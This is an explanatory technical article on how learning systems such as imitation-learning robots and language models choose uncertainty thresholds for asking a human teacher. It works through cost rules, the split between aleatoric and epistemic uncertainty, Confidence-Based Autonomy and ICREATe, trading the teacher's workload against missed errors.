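# When a learning system should ask its human overseer: choosing uncertainty thresholds to balance the teacher's workload against errors

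## What a query threshold is and what it trades off

A query threshold is the level of measured uncertainty above which a learning system stops acting alone and asks a person. Robots that copy a human demonstrator can work this way, as can game-playing programs and language models that learn from people's ratings. The *learner* is the system in training or under supervision, and the *teacher* is the human overseer. A *query* is the learner's request for the teacher's input on the current decision. The teacher may reply with a demonstration, a correction, a rating, a preference between two options, or an approval.

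The subject draws on older research into classifiers with a "reject option", which may decline to answer, and into active learning, in which a model picks the examples that people should label for it. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates the two by purpose, since rejection prevents wrong answers in use while active learning makes training more efficient. A learner that asks for help as it works serves both purposes, but they don't always favour the same queries. For example, a reading from a broken sensor is a good reason to stop and ask, but the learner gains very little from the answer.

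### The loop

At each decision, the learner computes an action and a score for how uncertain it is about that action. The score can be as simple as one minus the probability that a classifier gives its top answer. Another common choice is the disagreement within an *ensemble*, a group of models trained for the same task. The learner acts if the score is below the threshold; otherwise it asks the teacher and follows the answer. Many systems then add the situation and the answer to their training data and retrain. Retraining changes the scores on later decisions, so a threshold that worked at first may not keep working.

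Much of the work on robots builds on a method called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The usual way to train a robot by imitation is to record the teacher doing the task and fit a policy (a rule that maps situations to actions) to the recording, but the recording contains only the situations that a competent person gets into. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that a policy that errs with probability ε per step on the teacher's own path can make as many as T²ε errors over T steps, because one slip leads to unfamiliar situations and more slips. With a 1% error rate and 50 steps, that is up to 25 errors, compared with an expected half an error if slips did not compound. In DAgger, the teacher supplies the correct action for the situations that the learner itself reaches, and the learner repeatedly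 retrains on all the data so far. In a kart-racing video game, more laps of expert driving did not help an ordinary imitation learner, since the laps were nearly identical. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds, but each round added about 1,000 images, and the human expert had to give the correct steering for all of them. DAgger in this form has no query threshold, but later methods, several of which carry its name, add one.

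### Two kinds of uncertainty

*Epistemic uncertainty* comes from a lack of data, and more data of the right kind reduces it. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from noise, ambiguity or contradiction in the data itself. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives an example of each. Uncertainty about how a fair coin will land is aleatoric, because watching more flips doesn't make the next one easier to predict. A person who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure whether *kichwa* means "head" or "tail", but this uncertainty is epistemic because a dictionary can resolve it.

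A single score can hide the difference. Suppose a robot has to pass obstacles on the left or the right, and each of four models in an ensemble gives a probability for "left". At a familiar table, all four give 50%, because the teacher's demonstrations went left half the time. At an unfamiliar pile of boxes, two models give 100% and two give 0%. The average is 50% in both places, so its entropy, the usual measure of how spread out a prediction is, is also the same: one bit, the maximum for a two-way choice. A threshold on that entropy makes the robot ask the teacher in both places.

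A standard calculation pulls the two apart:

total uncertainty = average uncertainty of the individual models + disagreement between them

The average on the right represents the aleatoric part, and the disagreement represents the epistemic part. At the table the sum is 1 = 1 + 0, and at the boxes it is 1 = 0 + 1. *BALD-SAM* (2026), a method for outlining objects in images with a user's help, builds on the disagreement term because choosing queries by predictive uncertainty alone may conflate the two kinds of uncertainty.

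Which part of the uncertainty the threshold should apply to depends on what the query is for. If the query is meant to teach the learner, asking at the boxes is much more useful, because a demonstration there can bring the four models into agreement, while another one at the table only shows one more random choice. If the query is meant to prevent mistakes, a threshold on disagreement alone may not be enough. When one side of the table is sometimes wrong, a learner with that threshold will make mistakes there without asking. The teacher may also have information that the learner lacks. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that "irreducible" is relative to the setting, since an additional input feature can separate classes that used to overlap. A teacher who can see that someone has spilled water to the left of the table has such a feature.

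The split is also less reliable than the formula suggests. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" incoherently, and that the disagreement term only estimates how much uncertainty more data would remove. Because they find that this estimate can be highly inaccurate, anyone who sets a threshold on "epistemic uncertainty" still has to check it against the learner's actual errors.

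### Needless queries and missed errors

A query decision has four possible outcomes. If the learner asks when its own action would have been wrong, it catches an error. If it asks when its action would have been right, it makes a *needless query* (a false positive). If it acts alone, it may be right, or it may be wrong, which is a *missed error* (a false negative).

Three rates describe how a threshold performs. *Sensitivity* is the share of the learner's would-be errors on which it asks. *Specificity* is the share of its correct decisions on which it does not ask. The *query rate* is the share of all decisions on which it asks, so it measures the teacher's workload. The table below applies three thresholds to ten invented decisions, four of which the learner would get wrong.

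| Uncertainty score | Learner's own action | Threshold 0.90 | Threshold 0.60 | Threshold 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | wrong | caught error | caught error | caught error |
| 0.81 | right | acts, right | needless query | needless query |
| 0.74 | wrong | missed error | caught error | caught error |
| 0.66 | wrong | missed error | caught error | caught error |
| 0.52 | right | acts, right | acts, right | needless query |
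| 0.45 | right | acts, right | acts, right | needless query |
| 0.33 | wrong | missed error | missed error | caught error |
| 0.24 | right | acts, right | acts, right | acts, right |
| 0.15 | right | acts, right | acts, right | acts, right |
| 0.06 | right | acts, right | acts, right | acts, right |
| **Query rate** | | 10% | 40% | 70% |
| **Sensitivity** | | 25% | 75% | 100% |
| **Specificity** | | 100% | 83% | 50% |

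Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.30 prevents three missed errors but adds three needless queries. No threshold sorts these ten decisions perfectly, because one correct action has a higher uncertainty score (0.81) than one wrong action (0.33), and only a better way of scoring uncertainty would fix that. Researchers often plot the error rate against the share of cases the model declines to decide, which *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) calls the error-reject curve. Each threshold corresponds to a point on this curve, and better scoring would shift the whole curve.

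To estimate the teacher's workload from sensitivity and specificity, one also needs to know how often the learner is wrong. At the 0.60 threshold, three of the four queries in the table catch an error. If the learner improved until it erred on only 2% of decisions, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, then over 1,000 decisions the teacher would answer 15 queries that catch an error and about 163 that do not. Only about one query in twelve would catch an error, even though the learner would be far better than before.

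### When asking pays

The best threshold depends on how bad errors are relative to queries. We assume for now that the teacher is always right, and count each query as 1 penalty point. If an error counts as 20 points, the thresholds of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.30 in the table give totals of 61, 24 and 7, so 0.30 is best. If an error counts as only 2 points, the totals are 7, 6 and 7, so 0.60 is best.

The same comparison works for a single decision, and it can allow for a teacher who makes mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the learner is right and *h* the probability that the teacher is right. Let *E* be the cost of an error and *c* the cost of a query, in the same units. Acting alone has an expected cost of *E*(1 − *p*). Asking costs *c* for certain, plus *E*(1 − *h*) for the chance that the teacher gets it wrong. Asking is cheaper when

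*c* + *E*(1 − *h*) < *E*(1 − *p*).

Dividing by *E* and rearranging gives the rule:

*p* < *h* − *c*/*E*.

Suppose an error takes 20 minutes to correct, a query takes 1 minute, and the teacher is right 98% of the time. The learner should ask when its chance of being right, *p*, is below 0.98 − 1/20 = 0.93. At *p* = 0.90, acting alone takes an average of 2 minutes, including corrections, and asking takes 1.4. At *p* = 0.95, acting alone takes 1 minute and asking takes 1.4, so the learner should act without asking.

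With a teacher who is right 90% of the time, the cutoff drops to 0.85. The average loss from asking is now 3 minutes, so at *p* = 0.90 the learner should decide for itself, though it would have asked the better teacher. On an uncertainty score of 1 − *p*, the query threshold rises from 0.07 to 0.15. Assuming 90% is not especially pessimistic, since *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) puts the chance of a correct human answer at 80%.

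An early form of the rule appears in C. K. Chow's paper *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), which describes an optimum rejection rule for pattern recognition systems. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) traces the derivation to a 1957 paper by Chow. Chow's rule is the special case in which an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a fixed loss *c*, whatever happens to the rejected input afterwards. The system should then answer only when its probability of being right is above 1 − *c*. With *c* = 0.2, the example in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), it answers when that probability is above 0.8 and otherwise abstains.

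Chow's rule does not consider how likely the person who takes a rejected case is to be right. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) account for this in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. When asking carries no penalty, the best policy is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, add a penalty *c* for asking. They study a small model that passes hard cases to a larger one, but the mathematics is the same for a human. If the penalty for an error is 1, the small model should pass a case on when the larger one's chance of being right exceeds its own by more than *c*. For several experts and no penalty for asking, *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) compares the model with the expert most likely to be right.

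Using a fixed cutoff such as 0.93 assumes that the teacher is equally reliable on every case. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that a threshold on the first model's confidence alone is optimal under that assumption, and they show how it fails without it. For example, if a decision is pure noise, the learner and the teacher each have a 50% chance of being right. Under the fixed cutoff, the case goes to the teacher, who spends a minute on it and does no better. With *h* = 0.5, the full rule calls for a query only when *p* is below 0.45, so the learner keeps the case. Mixing aleatoric uncertainty into the score can therefore waste the teacher's time. Conversely, Mozannar and Sontag point out that an expert may have side information that the model lacks, in which case *h* stays high where *p* is low.

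### Setting the numbers

Chow's rule needs *p* to be a true probability, and learners rarely supply one. Hendrickx and colleagues warn that the rule is not appropriate when the confidence scores are estimates from data. The usual workaround is to try many thresholds on a validation set, where the answers are known, and keep the one with the lowest total penalty. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) does this with a formula that adds the penalty for the robot's errors to the penalty for its deferrals. When the penalty for an error is 20 times that for a deferral, the best threshold on the uncertainty score is 0.236, and the robot defers often. When the ratio is low, the best threshold is 1.0, and the robot never defers. The method leaves the user to guess this ratio, even though it can change the threshold fourfold.

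Some organisations cannot put a price on an error, for instance when an error harms a person and asking takes minutes of the overseer's time. They can still set a maximum error rate for the decisions the learner makes alone, or a minimum share of decisions it must handle. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that both approaches lead to the same kind of rule as an explicit price, which is to accept cases whose expected error is below some level and reject those above it. The score used to apply this rule doesn't have to be a probability, as long as it ranks cases correctly by expected error.

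The fee for a query can include more than the teacher's time. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can search for missing information itself or pay a fee to ask a human who is often busy. In its worked example, the agent should ask immediately if the fee is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if the fee is 3, after three if it is 8, and after six if it is 60.

A system may also have more than two options. *CATWAY* (2026) lets a robot carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. In its example, the penalty for an unsafe instruction is 20 for carrying it out, 2 for asking and 0 for refusing. For a clear instruction, the penalties are 0, 1 and 4. If those are the only two possibilities, minimizing the expected penalty gives two thresholds. The robot should act when the chance of danger is below about 5%, ask when it is between 5% and 60%, and refuse when it is above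 60%.

### What an answer is worth as a lesson

So far each answer has counted for one decision only. If the learner retrains, the answer also prevents some later errors. Let *V* be the expected saving. The net cost of a query is then *c* − *V*, and the rule becomes

*p* < *h* − (*c* − *V*)/*E*.

Early in training, one demonstration might lower the error rate by a tenth of a percentage point over the next 40 decisions. At 20 minutes per error, that saves 40 × 0.001 × 20 = 0.8 minutes. The net time spent on the query falls from 1 minute to 0.2, and with the 98% teacher the cutoff rises from 0.93 to 0.97. After thousands of demonstrations, one more barely lowers the error rate, so the cutoff returns to about 0.93. The learner should therefore ask more often early in training than its immediate risk of error would justify.

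Estimating *V* is the hard part. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (Herde, Huseljic and colleagues, 2021) describes a direct method called expected error reduction, which retrains the model with each answer the teacher might give to each candidate query and estimates how many errors would remain. This takes a great deal of computation, so most systems use an uncertainty score instead. That brings back the problem with blended scores, because a noisy case can score high even if the model would learn nothing from it.

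### Too many queries, or too few

A threshold that triggers queries too easily fills the training set with near-copies of existing examples, like the expert's laps in the kart game. Smarter selection does not fully prevent this. *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* (2025) finds that BatchBALD, a popular method for choosing queries in groups, still tends to pick similar points, and attributes this to conflating epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

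Needless queries can also wear out the teacher. Herde and colleagues observe that traditional active learning assumes an all-knowing annotator who never tires and charges the same for every question, whereas real people make mistakes and can be reluctant to answer when they are tired or the question is complicated. In the cost rule, fatigue lowers *h* and raises *c*, and the frequency of alerts can change how accurately people respond. A needless query therefore takes up the teacher's time and may also make the next answer worse.

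A threshold that triggers queries too rarely lets errors through, and in a task with many steps those errors compound. It also leaves gaps in the training data. Ross and colleagues found such a gap when they trained a learner on expert play of *Super Mario Bros.* The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before an obstacle, so the recordings never showed Mario standing right up against one, and the learner often got stuck in that position.

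Asking the teacher could fill a gap in the learner's training, but the learner will ask only if its uncertainty score rises there, and the score may stay low. Hüllermeier and Waegeman reproduce an image that a neural network misclassified as "stone wall" with 87.63% certainty. With the 0.85 cutoff from the example above, a learner would act on that answer without asking. It would then get no label for the image, so retraining could not correct the mistake, and the teacher would have no record of it.

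## Confidence-Based Autonomy (2009): separate thresholds for unfamiliar and ambiguous situations

A learning system can avoid confusing missing data with noisy data by keeping two scores, each with its own threshold. *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (Chernova and Veloso, 2009) describes an early system that does this and computes both thresholds from the teacher's demonstrations. The system appeared about two years before DAgger, and the survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that it also tries to train the policy on the situations that the learner's own actions lead to.

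The learner chooses from a short list of actions, such as "forward", "left" and "right". Its policy is a classifier, which takes a list of numbers describing the situation and returns an action and a confidence score. The learner acts alone only if the situation is close enough to one that the teacher has demonstrated and the classifier's confidence is high enough. If either test fails, it stops and asks for a demonstration. After each demonstration, it retrains the classifier and recomputes the thresholds for both tests. At the start it has no data, so it asks about everything. While it waits for a demonstration, it keeps reading its sensors, and it carries on alone if the situation changes to one that passes both tests.

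### The distance threshold

The distance test detects unfamiliar situations. The learner finds the distance from each demonstration to the most similar other demonstration, averages these distances, and sets the threshold at three times the average. If the average is 0.5, the threshold is 1.5, and the learner asks whenever no demonstration lies within 1.5 of its current situation.

A classifier can be highly confident in unfamiliar situations, so its confidence alone is not a reliable way to detect them. Chernova and Veloso give an example in which the demonstrations form a ring around an empty region. Many classifiers are most confident in the middle of the ring, where the teacher has given no demonstrations.

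An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose 24 demonstrations of the same action lie evenly around a circle of radius 5, and the classifier represents them as a single bell-shaped cloud (a Gaussian distribution). The cloud is densest at its centre, about 2.7 times as dense as on the circle, so any density threshold low enough to let the learner act near its examples would also let it act in the empty middle. The distance test avoids this mistake. Neighbouring demonstrations are 1.3 apart, so the threshold is three times that, or 3.9. The centre is 5 away from every demonstration, so the learner asks the teacher there.

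The multiple of three is a rule of thumb, though, and the result depends on how the teacher spaced the demonstrations. With 12 demonstrations on the same circle, neighbours are 2.6 apart and the threshold is 7.8, so the learner would treat the centre as familiar. Near-copies lower the threshold instead. If the teacher went round the 24-point circle twice and each point in the second round was 0.1 from the matching point in the first, the threshold would shrink to 0.3, and the learner would ask even when it was halfway between two neighbouring points of the original 24.

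Neural networks can also give high scores to inputs that were not in their training data. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a language model planned a robot's actions and sometimes proposed impossible ones, such as picking up a table. The robot selected some of these actions because its learned estimates of how well they would turn out were too high.

### Three ways a single confidence threshold fails

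The confidence test is for ambiguous situations, where the teacher has shown different actions in states that look alike to the learner. This can happen because the teacher is inconsistent, the sensors are noisy, or the teacher can see something the learner can't.

Designers of earlier systems picked a single confidence threshold by hand. Chernova's doctoral thesis, *Confidence-Based Robot Policy Learning from Demonstration* (2009), cites values of 0.5 and 0.25. A fixed threshold can be good enough for a simple task. In the thesis, a Sony AIBO robot dog used one while learning to walk round a small maze from 53 demonstrations over five laps. Chernova and Veloso illustrate three problems with using one fixed threshold for harder tasks.

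If the examples of two actions are completely separate, the classifier can get them all right, but a strict threshold still makes the learner ask needlessly about many of them, 28% of the points in the paper's illustration. If the examples overlap, the same kind of threshold can be too loose, and the learner acts alone where its choice is little better than a guess. The third problem arises when the examples of one action are tightly bunched and those of another are spread out. A threshold that suits one action then puts 42% of the other action's points in the "ask" region. Because a real task has many actions and many borders between them, a learner with a single threshold can ask about things it already knows and still fail to ask when it needs help.

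### One threshold for each decision boundary

The system instead computes a separate threshold for each *decision boundary*, meaning the border of a region in which the classifier picks a particular action. The learner holds back some of the demonstrations from training and then tests the classifier on them. For each boundary, it collects the cases in which the classifier picked that region's action and the teacher had shown a different one. The threshold is the classifier's average confidence on those mistakes. Here is the calculation with invented scores:

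| Action the classifier picked | Confidence on held-out mistakes | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.52, 0.58, 0.61, 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Forward | 0.80, 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Right | none | 0 |

Suppose the classifier's confidence in its chosen action is 0.70. If the action is "left", the learner goes ahead, because its mistaken choices of "left" have mostly come with lower confidence. If the action is "forward", it asks the teacher. If the action is "right", it goes ahead at any confidence.

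On the illustrated data, these thresholds fix all three problems. Where the actions are separable, the learner no longer asks needlessly, and where they overlap, most of the overlap falls in the "ask" region. Chernova and Veloso also applied the method to four kinds of classifier on another small dataset. All four classified between 98.5% and 99.1% of the points correctly, got at most 0.4% wrong and left the rest for the teacher. The highest threshold was 0.012 for one classifier and 335.33 for another. Each type measures confidence on its own scale, so a hand-picked value such as 0.5 would have been meaningless for some of them.

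The rule's weakness is its use of an average, which doesn't fix the share of mistakes the threshold catches. In the table, the threshold for "left" catches three of the four held-out mistakes and misses the one at 0.77. If the mistakes were at 0.20, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.90, the average would be 0.725 and the threshold would miss three of the four. Chernova and Veloso chose the average to avoid overfitting to noisy data, and they suggest the maximum for anyone who wants to be more cautious. The maximum would catch every held-out mistake but cause more needless queries.

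A threshold of zero is also risky when there are few held-out examples. If the classifier is wrong 10% of the time when it predicts a right turn, there is a 35% chance that ten such test cases will include no mistakes, and the learner would then stop asking about right turns.

### Which uncertainty each threshold measures

The distance threshold deals with epistemic uncertainty. A demonstration in an unfamiliar situation gives the learner a data point there, so it has no reason to ask about that situation again. The confidence threshold deals mainly with aleatoric uncertainty, though early in training two actions may seem to overlap only because the learner has few examples of either.

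Ambiguous situations can add to the teacher's workload. In an example from Chernova, a humanoid robot has to walk around a post, and when it stands directly in front of it, the teacher picks left or right at random. The robot's confidence stays low there, so it keeps asking.

Chernova's solution lets the robot learn that it can choose between actions. The algorithm looks for clusters of low-confidence examples with more than one action and relabels each cluster as an option, such as "left or right". The robot then picks between the demonstrated actions at random, in proportion to how often the teacher chose them. Chernova tested the algorithm with and without options on the same recorded demonstrations, in 20 random orders. With options, the robot reached a policy that covered every situation with high confidence in 90% of trials, compared with 20% without them. The average number of demonstrations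 fell from 100 to 67, and most of the reduction came from the places where the teacher's choices conflicted.

The remedy assumes that all the conflicting actions are acceptable. That is true of the post, but a noisy sensor or a teacher who pressed the wrong key can produce the same pattern in the data. In those cases the robot would stop asking and sometimes choose the wrong action at random.

### The driving experiment

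Chernova and Veloso tested the system in a simulated highway game. The learner's car travels at a constant 60 mph among cars doing 20 to 40 mph, so it has to change lanes to avoid them. The road has three traffic lanes and two shoulders. The learner's inputs are its current lane and a noisy measurement of the distance to the nearest car in each traffic lane. A car that always stays in the middle lane spends 30% of its time in contact with other cars.

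"Confidence-Based Autonomy" compared five ways of choosing demonstrations. Each learner began with the same 300 examples, from about a minute of the teacher's driving, and then drove 1,000 time steps on a stretch of road it had not trained on.

| How the learner got its demonstrations | Total | Total minus the first 300 | Final collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher decided what to show | about 1,300 | about 1,000 | 2.7% |
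| The learner asked, with the best hand-set confidence threshold | 1,008 | 708 | 3.8% |
| The learner asked, with a computed threshold for each boundary | 504 | 204 | 1.9% |
| The teacher corrected mistakes, and the learner never asked | 547 | 247 | 0% |
| The learner asked, with computed thresholds, and the teacher corrected mistakes | 703 | 403 | 0% |

The computed thresholds halved the total number of demonstrations compared with the single threshold. The reduction was 71% excluding the 300 demonstrations that every learner received. The comparison favored the single threshold, because the researchers tried several values for it and reported the best. Setting the separate thresholds by hand would have been impractical, because the number of regions in the learner's model varied between 9 and 41 during training.

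The differences in collision rate are less convincing. The rate is the share of time steps the car spends touching another car, so 1.9% and 3.8% are 19 and 38 steps out of 1,000. A few long scrapes could explain much of that gap, and the paper doesn't report how much the rates varied across repeated runs. The experiment also doesn't show how much the distance threshold contributed, because none of the five methods removes only that threshold.

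The car learned poorly when the teacher chose what to demonstrate. After 500 demonstrations, it mostly drove on the empty left shoulder. After 600, it mostly used the centre lane but had not learned to avoid other cars, and its collision rate was 38.8%, higher than if it had always driven straight ahead. The teacher couldn't see the learner's confidence scores, so she had to guess which examples it needed. By the time she saw a collision, the car had already made the decision that caused it.

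### Confident mistakes

Neither kind of threshold eliminated collisions. The remaining collisions typically happened when the car merged too close to another vehicle and touched its bumper. These situations resembled ones the teacher had demonstrated, and the classifier was confident, so they passed both tests. The learner had generalized too far from its examples, and its scores did not show this.

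Stricter thresholds are a poor way to catch confident mistakes. To catch a mistake that the classifier makes with 95% confidence, the learner has to ask about every decision with a confidence of 95% or less, including the correct ones. If confidence scores are distributed the same way for wrong decisions as for right ones, asking about the least confident 10% of decisions catches only about 10% of the errors, which is no better than checking decisions at random. This limit applies to any system that uses an uncertainty score to decide when to ask, however it sets the threshold.

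The information has to come from outside the learner, and in Confidence-Based Autonomy it comes from the teacher, who watches the learner drive and can correct it without being asked. The learner stores the situation in which it made each decision, and the correction applies to that situation. If the car is already too close to the one in front, for example, the teacher can indicate that it should have changed lanes a moment earlier.

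The learner requested 83% of all demonstrations in the full system, mostly in the first few minutes. By the end it rarely asked, and 73% of the last 100 demonstrations were corrections. A teacher who stopped watching once requests became rare would have missed the stage when corrections mattered most.

Although corrections are effective, the learner's requests are also useful because they reduce collisions during training. The version with corrections alone reached the same collision rate as the full system with 156 fewer demonstrations, a difference Chernova and Veloso attribute to needless queries. However, it had 278 collisions during training, compared with 188 for the full system. The full system therefore used about 1.7 extra demonstrations for each collision it avoided, which is well worth doing for a real car but not in a computer game.

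*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) studies confident mistakes in other systems that come from systematic biases in the training data. Its method groups cases by similarity and by the model's confidence, asks a human about samples from the groups, and uses the answers to decide which groups to sample next. The human therefore checks some predictions that a query threshold would have let through.

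Language models make such mistakes too. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, show that a model can give a false answer with high certainty even when it has the correct knowledge. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, studied a different cause by asking models about texts that give words a special meaning, such as a contract in which "Trademarks" covers only the names on an attached list, and leaving out the definition. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 229 of 761 questions wrong on an invented vocabulary. When they asked it those 229 questions ten more times each, it repeated its wrong answer every time on 93 of them.

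Wu and Xiao then tested whether uncertainty could flag the errors. For common words with a new meaning, a randomly chosen wrong answer had a more uncertain score than a randomly chosen right one 56% of the time when the score was disagreement between repeated answers, and 46% of the time when it was the model's stated confidence. Chance would give 50%. Asking another model may not help much, since DeepSeek also failed on 78% of the questions that GPT-6-astra got wrong, compared with an expected 29% if their errors were unrelated. Supplying the missing definition from the source did help, raising DeepSeek's accuracy on the full set from 70% to 97%. With a definition that it wrote from its own knowledge, DeepSeek reached only 71%.

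*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested an Apple language model that runs on the user's device. The model's stated confidence averaged about 99% and was almost useless for spotting errors, but agreement between five answers to the same question separated right from wrong on trivia and mathematics. A better confidence score can therefore expose errors that vary from one attempt to the next, though it can't do much about errors the model repeats every time because it lacks a fact.

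### Limits, and what came later

The evidence for Confidence-Based Autonomy is narrow. The comparison between thresholds comes from one simulated task with one teacher, who was one of the authors. The thesis adds tests on real robots, but these also used simple descriptions of the world, such as the robot's position relative to a post. The distance between two situations is easy to interpret when each is described by a handful of numbers, but when each is a camera image with many thousands of pixels, a small change in lighting can alter the distance more than an obstacle does.

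The learner also has to be able to stop and wait. The driving simulator paused for each request, but traffic on a real motorway would keep moving. When Chernova taught robots to walk to coloured beacons, a single robot waited an average of two seconds for an answer. A car at 60 mph travels more than 50 metres in that time. With seven robots and one teacher, the average wait rose to 12 seconds, and the teacher had more than one request pending for over 13 minutes of the session.

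Researchers have since replaced both measures. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, use disagreement within an ensemble to detect unfamiliar situations, since neural networks handle complex inputs and large datasets better than most measures that compare a situation directly with stored examples. Some researchers still use distance, but they compare situations in the internal representation of the robot's neural network. In *Adapting by Analogy* (2025), a robot asks an expert when the encoded scene is not similar enough to those in its training data. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) derives its distance thresholds from the distances among the training examples, much as Chernova and Veloso did.

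Some newer systems learn to predict failure instead of using a classifier's raw confidence. *SAFE* (2025) trains a detector on the internal features of general-purpose robot models to estimate how likely the robot is to fail at its task. *CalVLA* (2026) trains the robot model's own confidence on task outcomes, without a separate detector.

Automatic threshold setting has been harder to carry over to later methods. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) notes that previous methods in which the robot decides when to ask need either tuning for each task or a hand-set intervention rate. People still correct robots without waiting for a request. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes HG-DAgger, in which an expert takes over when the robot struggles, and BC-Z, which collects such corrections across many tasks.

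## ICREATe (2023): asking when knowledge is missing and when teaching contradicts itself

ICREATe is a method for teaching robots and game-playing programs in which the learner alerts its teacher when it has seen nothing like its current situation or when the teacher's earlier feedback about such situations conflicts. Celemin and Kober designed it for non-expert teachers who make mistakes (*Knowledge- and ambiguity-aware robot learning from corrective and evaluative feedback*, 2023). It keeps Confidence-Based Autonomy's distinction between unfamiliar and ambiguous situations, with a threshold for each. Neural networks now produce the score compared with each threshold, so the learner can work from screen images as well as short lists of measurements.

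### How feedback becomes training data

The learner chooses from a fixed list of actions, and the teacher can step in at any moment. If the teacher takes over the controls, the learner carries out the teacher's action and stores it as the right one for that situation. The teacher can also reward or punish the action the learner has just taken. The learner treats a reward like a demonstration of the same action. A punishment carries less information because it rules out one action without picking another. If the actions are "left", "forward" and "right", a reward for "left" becomes the training target (1, 0, 0), and a punishment for "left" becomes (0, 1, 1), which slightly raises the probability of the other two.

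Having two kinds of feedback gives the teacher more ways to be inconsistent. A teacher may demonstrate "left" and later punish it, or reward "left" and later demonstrate "right". ICREATe counts both as contradictions.

### Ensemble variance and mistake prediction

The policy is an ensemble of network branches, called heads, that share their first layer. Each head gives a probability for every action, and the learner takes the action with the highest average probability. The heads differ in depth, width, starting weights and the random batches of data they train on, so their outputs tend to be similar in situations like those in the training data and to differ elsewhere. The variance of these outputs is the epistemic score.

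Suppose four heads give "left" probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. Their variance is 0.16, which is high given that the maximum for numbers between 0 and 1 is 0.25. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4 disagree less, and their variance is only 0.01. If all four heads give 0.5, as the four models did at the familiar table in the earlier example, the variance is zero, so ICREATe needs another score to detect contradictory feedback.

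That score comes from an additional branch of the network, which learns to predict the policy's mistakes on its own training data. For each stored example, the target is 1 if the policy fails to choose an action that the teacher demonstrated or rewarded, or if it still chooses one that the teacher punished. Otherwise the target is 0. The branch predicts this target from the situation alone, and its output, a probability, is the aleatoric score. The idea is that a large enough network, trained for long enough, can fit any consistent set of examples, so it will keep failing only where the examples conflict.

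For example, if the teacher has answered ten times in the same situation, six times "left" and four times "right", a well-trained policy chooses "left" and fails to match the other four answers. The aleatoric score then approaches 0.4. It approaches zero if all ten answers are the same, and 0.5 if they are split evenly between two actions.

Two properties of the score affect how to set a threshold on it. Early in training, the score is also high on the many examples the policy has not yet fitted. Celemin and Kober regard this as a good side effect because it draws extra feedback to those examples. The score also measures disagreement with the teacher's recorded feedback, which may be wrong. If a teacher is wrong 40% of the time, the score is about 0.4 even when the learner has worked out the right action.

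### What an alert does, and what silence means

The learner alerts the teacher whenever either score exceeds its threshold, and carries on with its chosen action while the alert is showing. The teacher can correct the action, reward it, punish it or do nothing. In Confidence-Based Autonomy, by contrast, the learner stops and waits for a demonstration.

ICREATe treats a lack of feedback as approval once the teacher has had time to react. Celemin and Kober model human reaction times as a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 0.28 seconds, and set the grace period to the time by which 95% of reactions have occurred, about 1.3 seconds. If the alert continues for longer than that without any feedback, the learner stores each further action as though the teacher had rewarded it. The teacher can suspend this rule by signalling either "I am busy" or "I don't know whether this is right".

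Silent approval gives the learner training data without extra work for the teacher, but it works only if the teacher is watching. If the teacher has looked away without pressing either button, the learner stores its own mistakes as correct answers. Retraining on them makes the heads agree and the policy match its data, so both scores fall and the learner can stop alerting the teacher to errors that the thresholds had caught before.

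### The missing thresholds

The article's pseudocode has a symbol for each threshold, but the article gives no values and no rule for choosing them. A two-page forerunner, Celemin and Kober (2021), *Uncertainties based queries for Interactive policy learning with evaluations and corrections*, doesn't give them either. According to the 2023 article, the source code will be published, but Delft University of Technology's online record of the article has no link to the code.

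The omission matters because small changes in the threshold on predicted mistakes can have large effects. Suppose a task has two actions, the teacher is wrong 40% of the time, and, for simplicity, the learner treats each situation separately. With many answers, the aleatoric score settles near 0.4, so a threshold of 0.3 would keep the alert on indefinitely, even in situations where the learner already chooses correctly. With a threshold of 0.45, the alert would stop once two answers out of three agreed, but the majority of three answers from this teacher is wrong 35% of the time. The epistemic threshold needs a separate number, since 0.3 is above the highest variance the ensemble can produce.

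A good threshold can also depend on what the learner is doing. In *Uncertainty-Aware Data Aggregation for Deep Imitation Learning* (2019), Cui, Isele and colleagues studied a simulated car that hands control to a human driver when its uncertainty is above a fixed threshold. On empty roads in a familiar town, the car's median uncertainty was 0.69 when following the road and 0.87 when turning right. A threshold of 0.8 would flag most right turns but less than half of the road following. The trade-off between caught errors and false alarms also differed between driving commands, and Cui and colleagues conclude that each command should have its own threshold.

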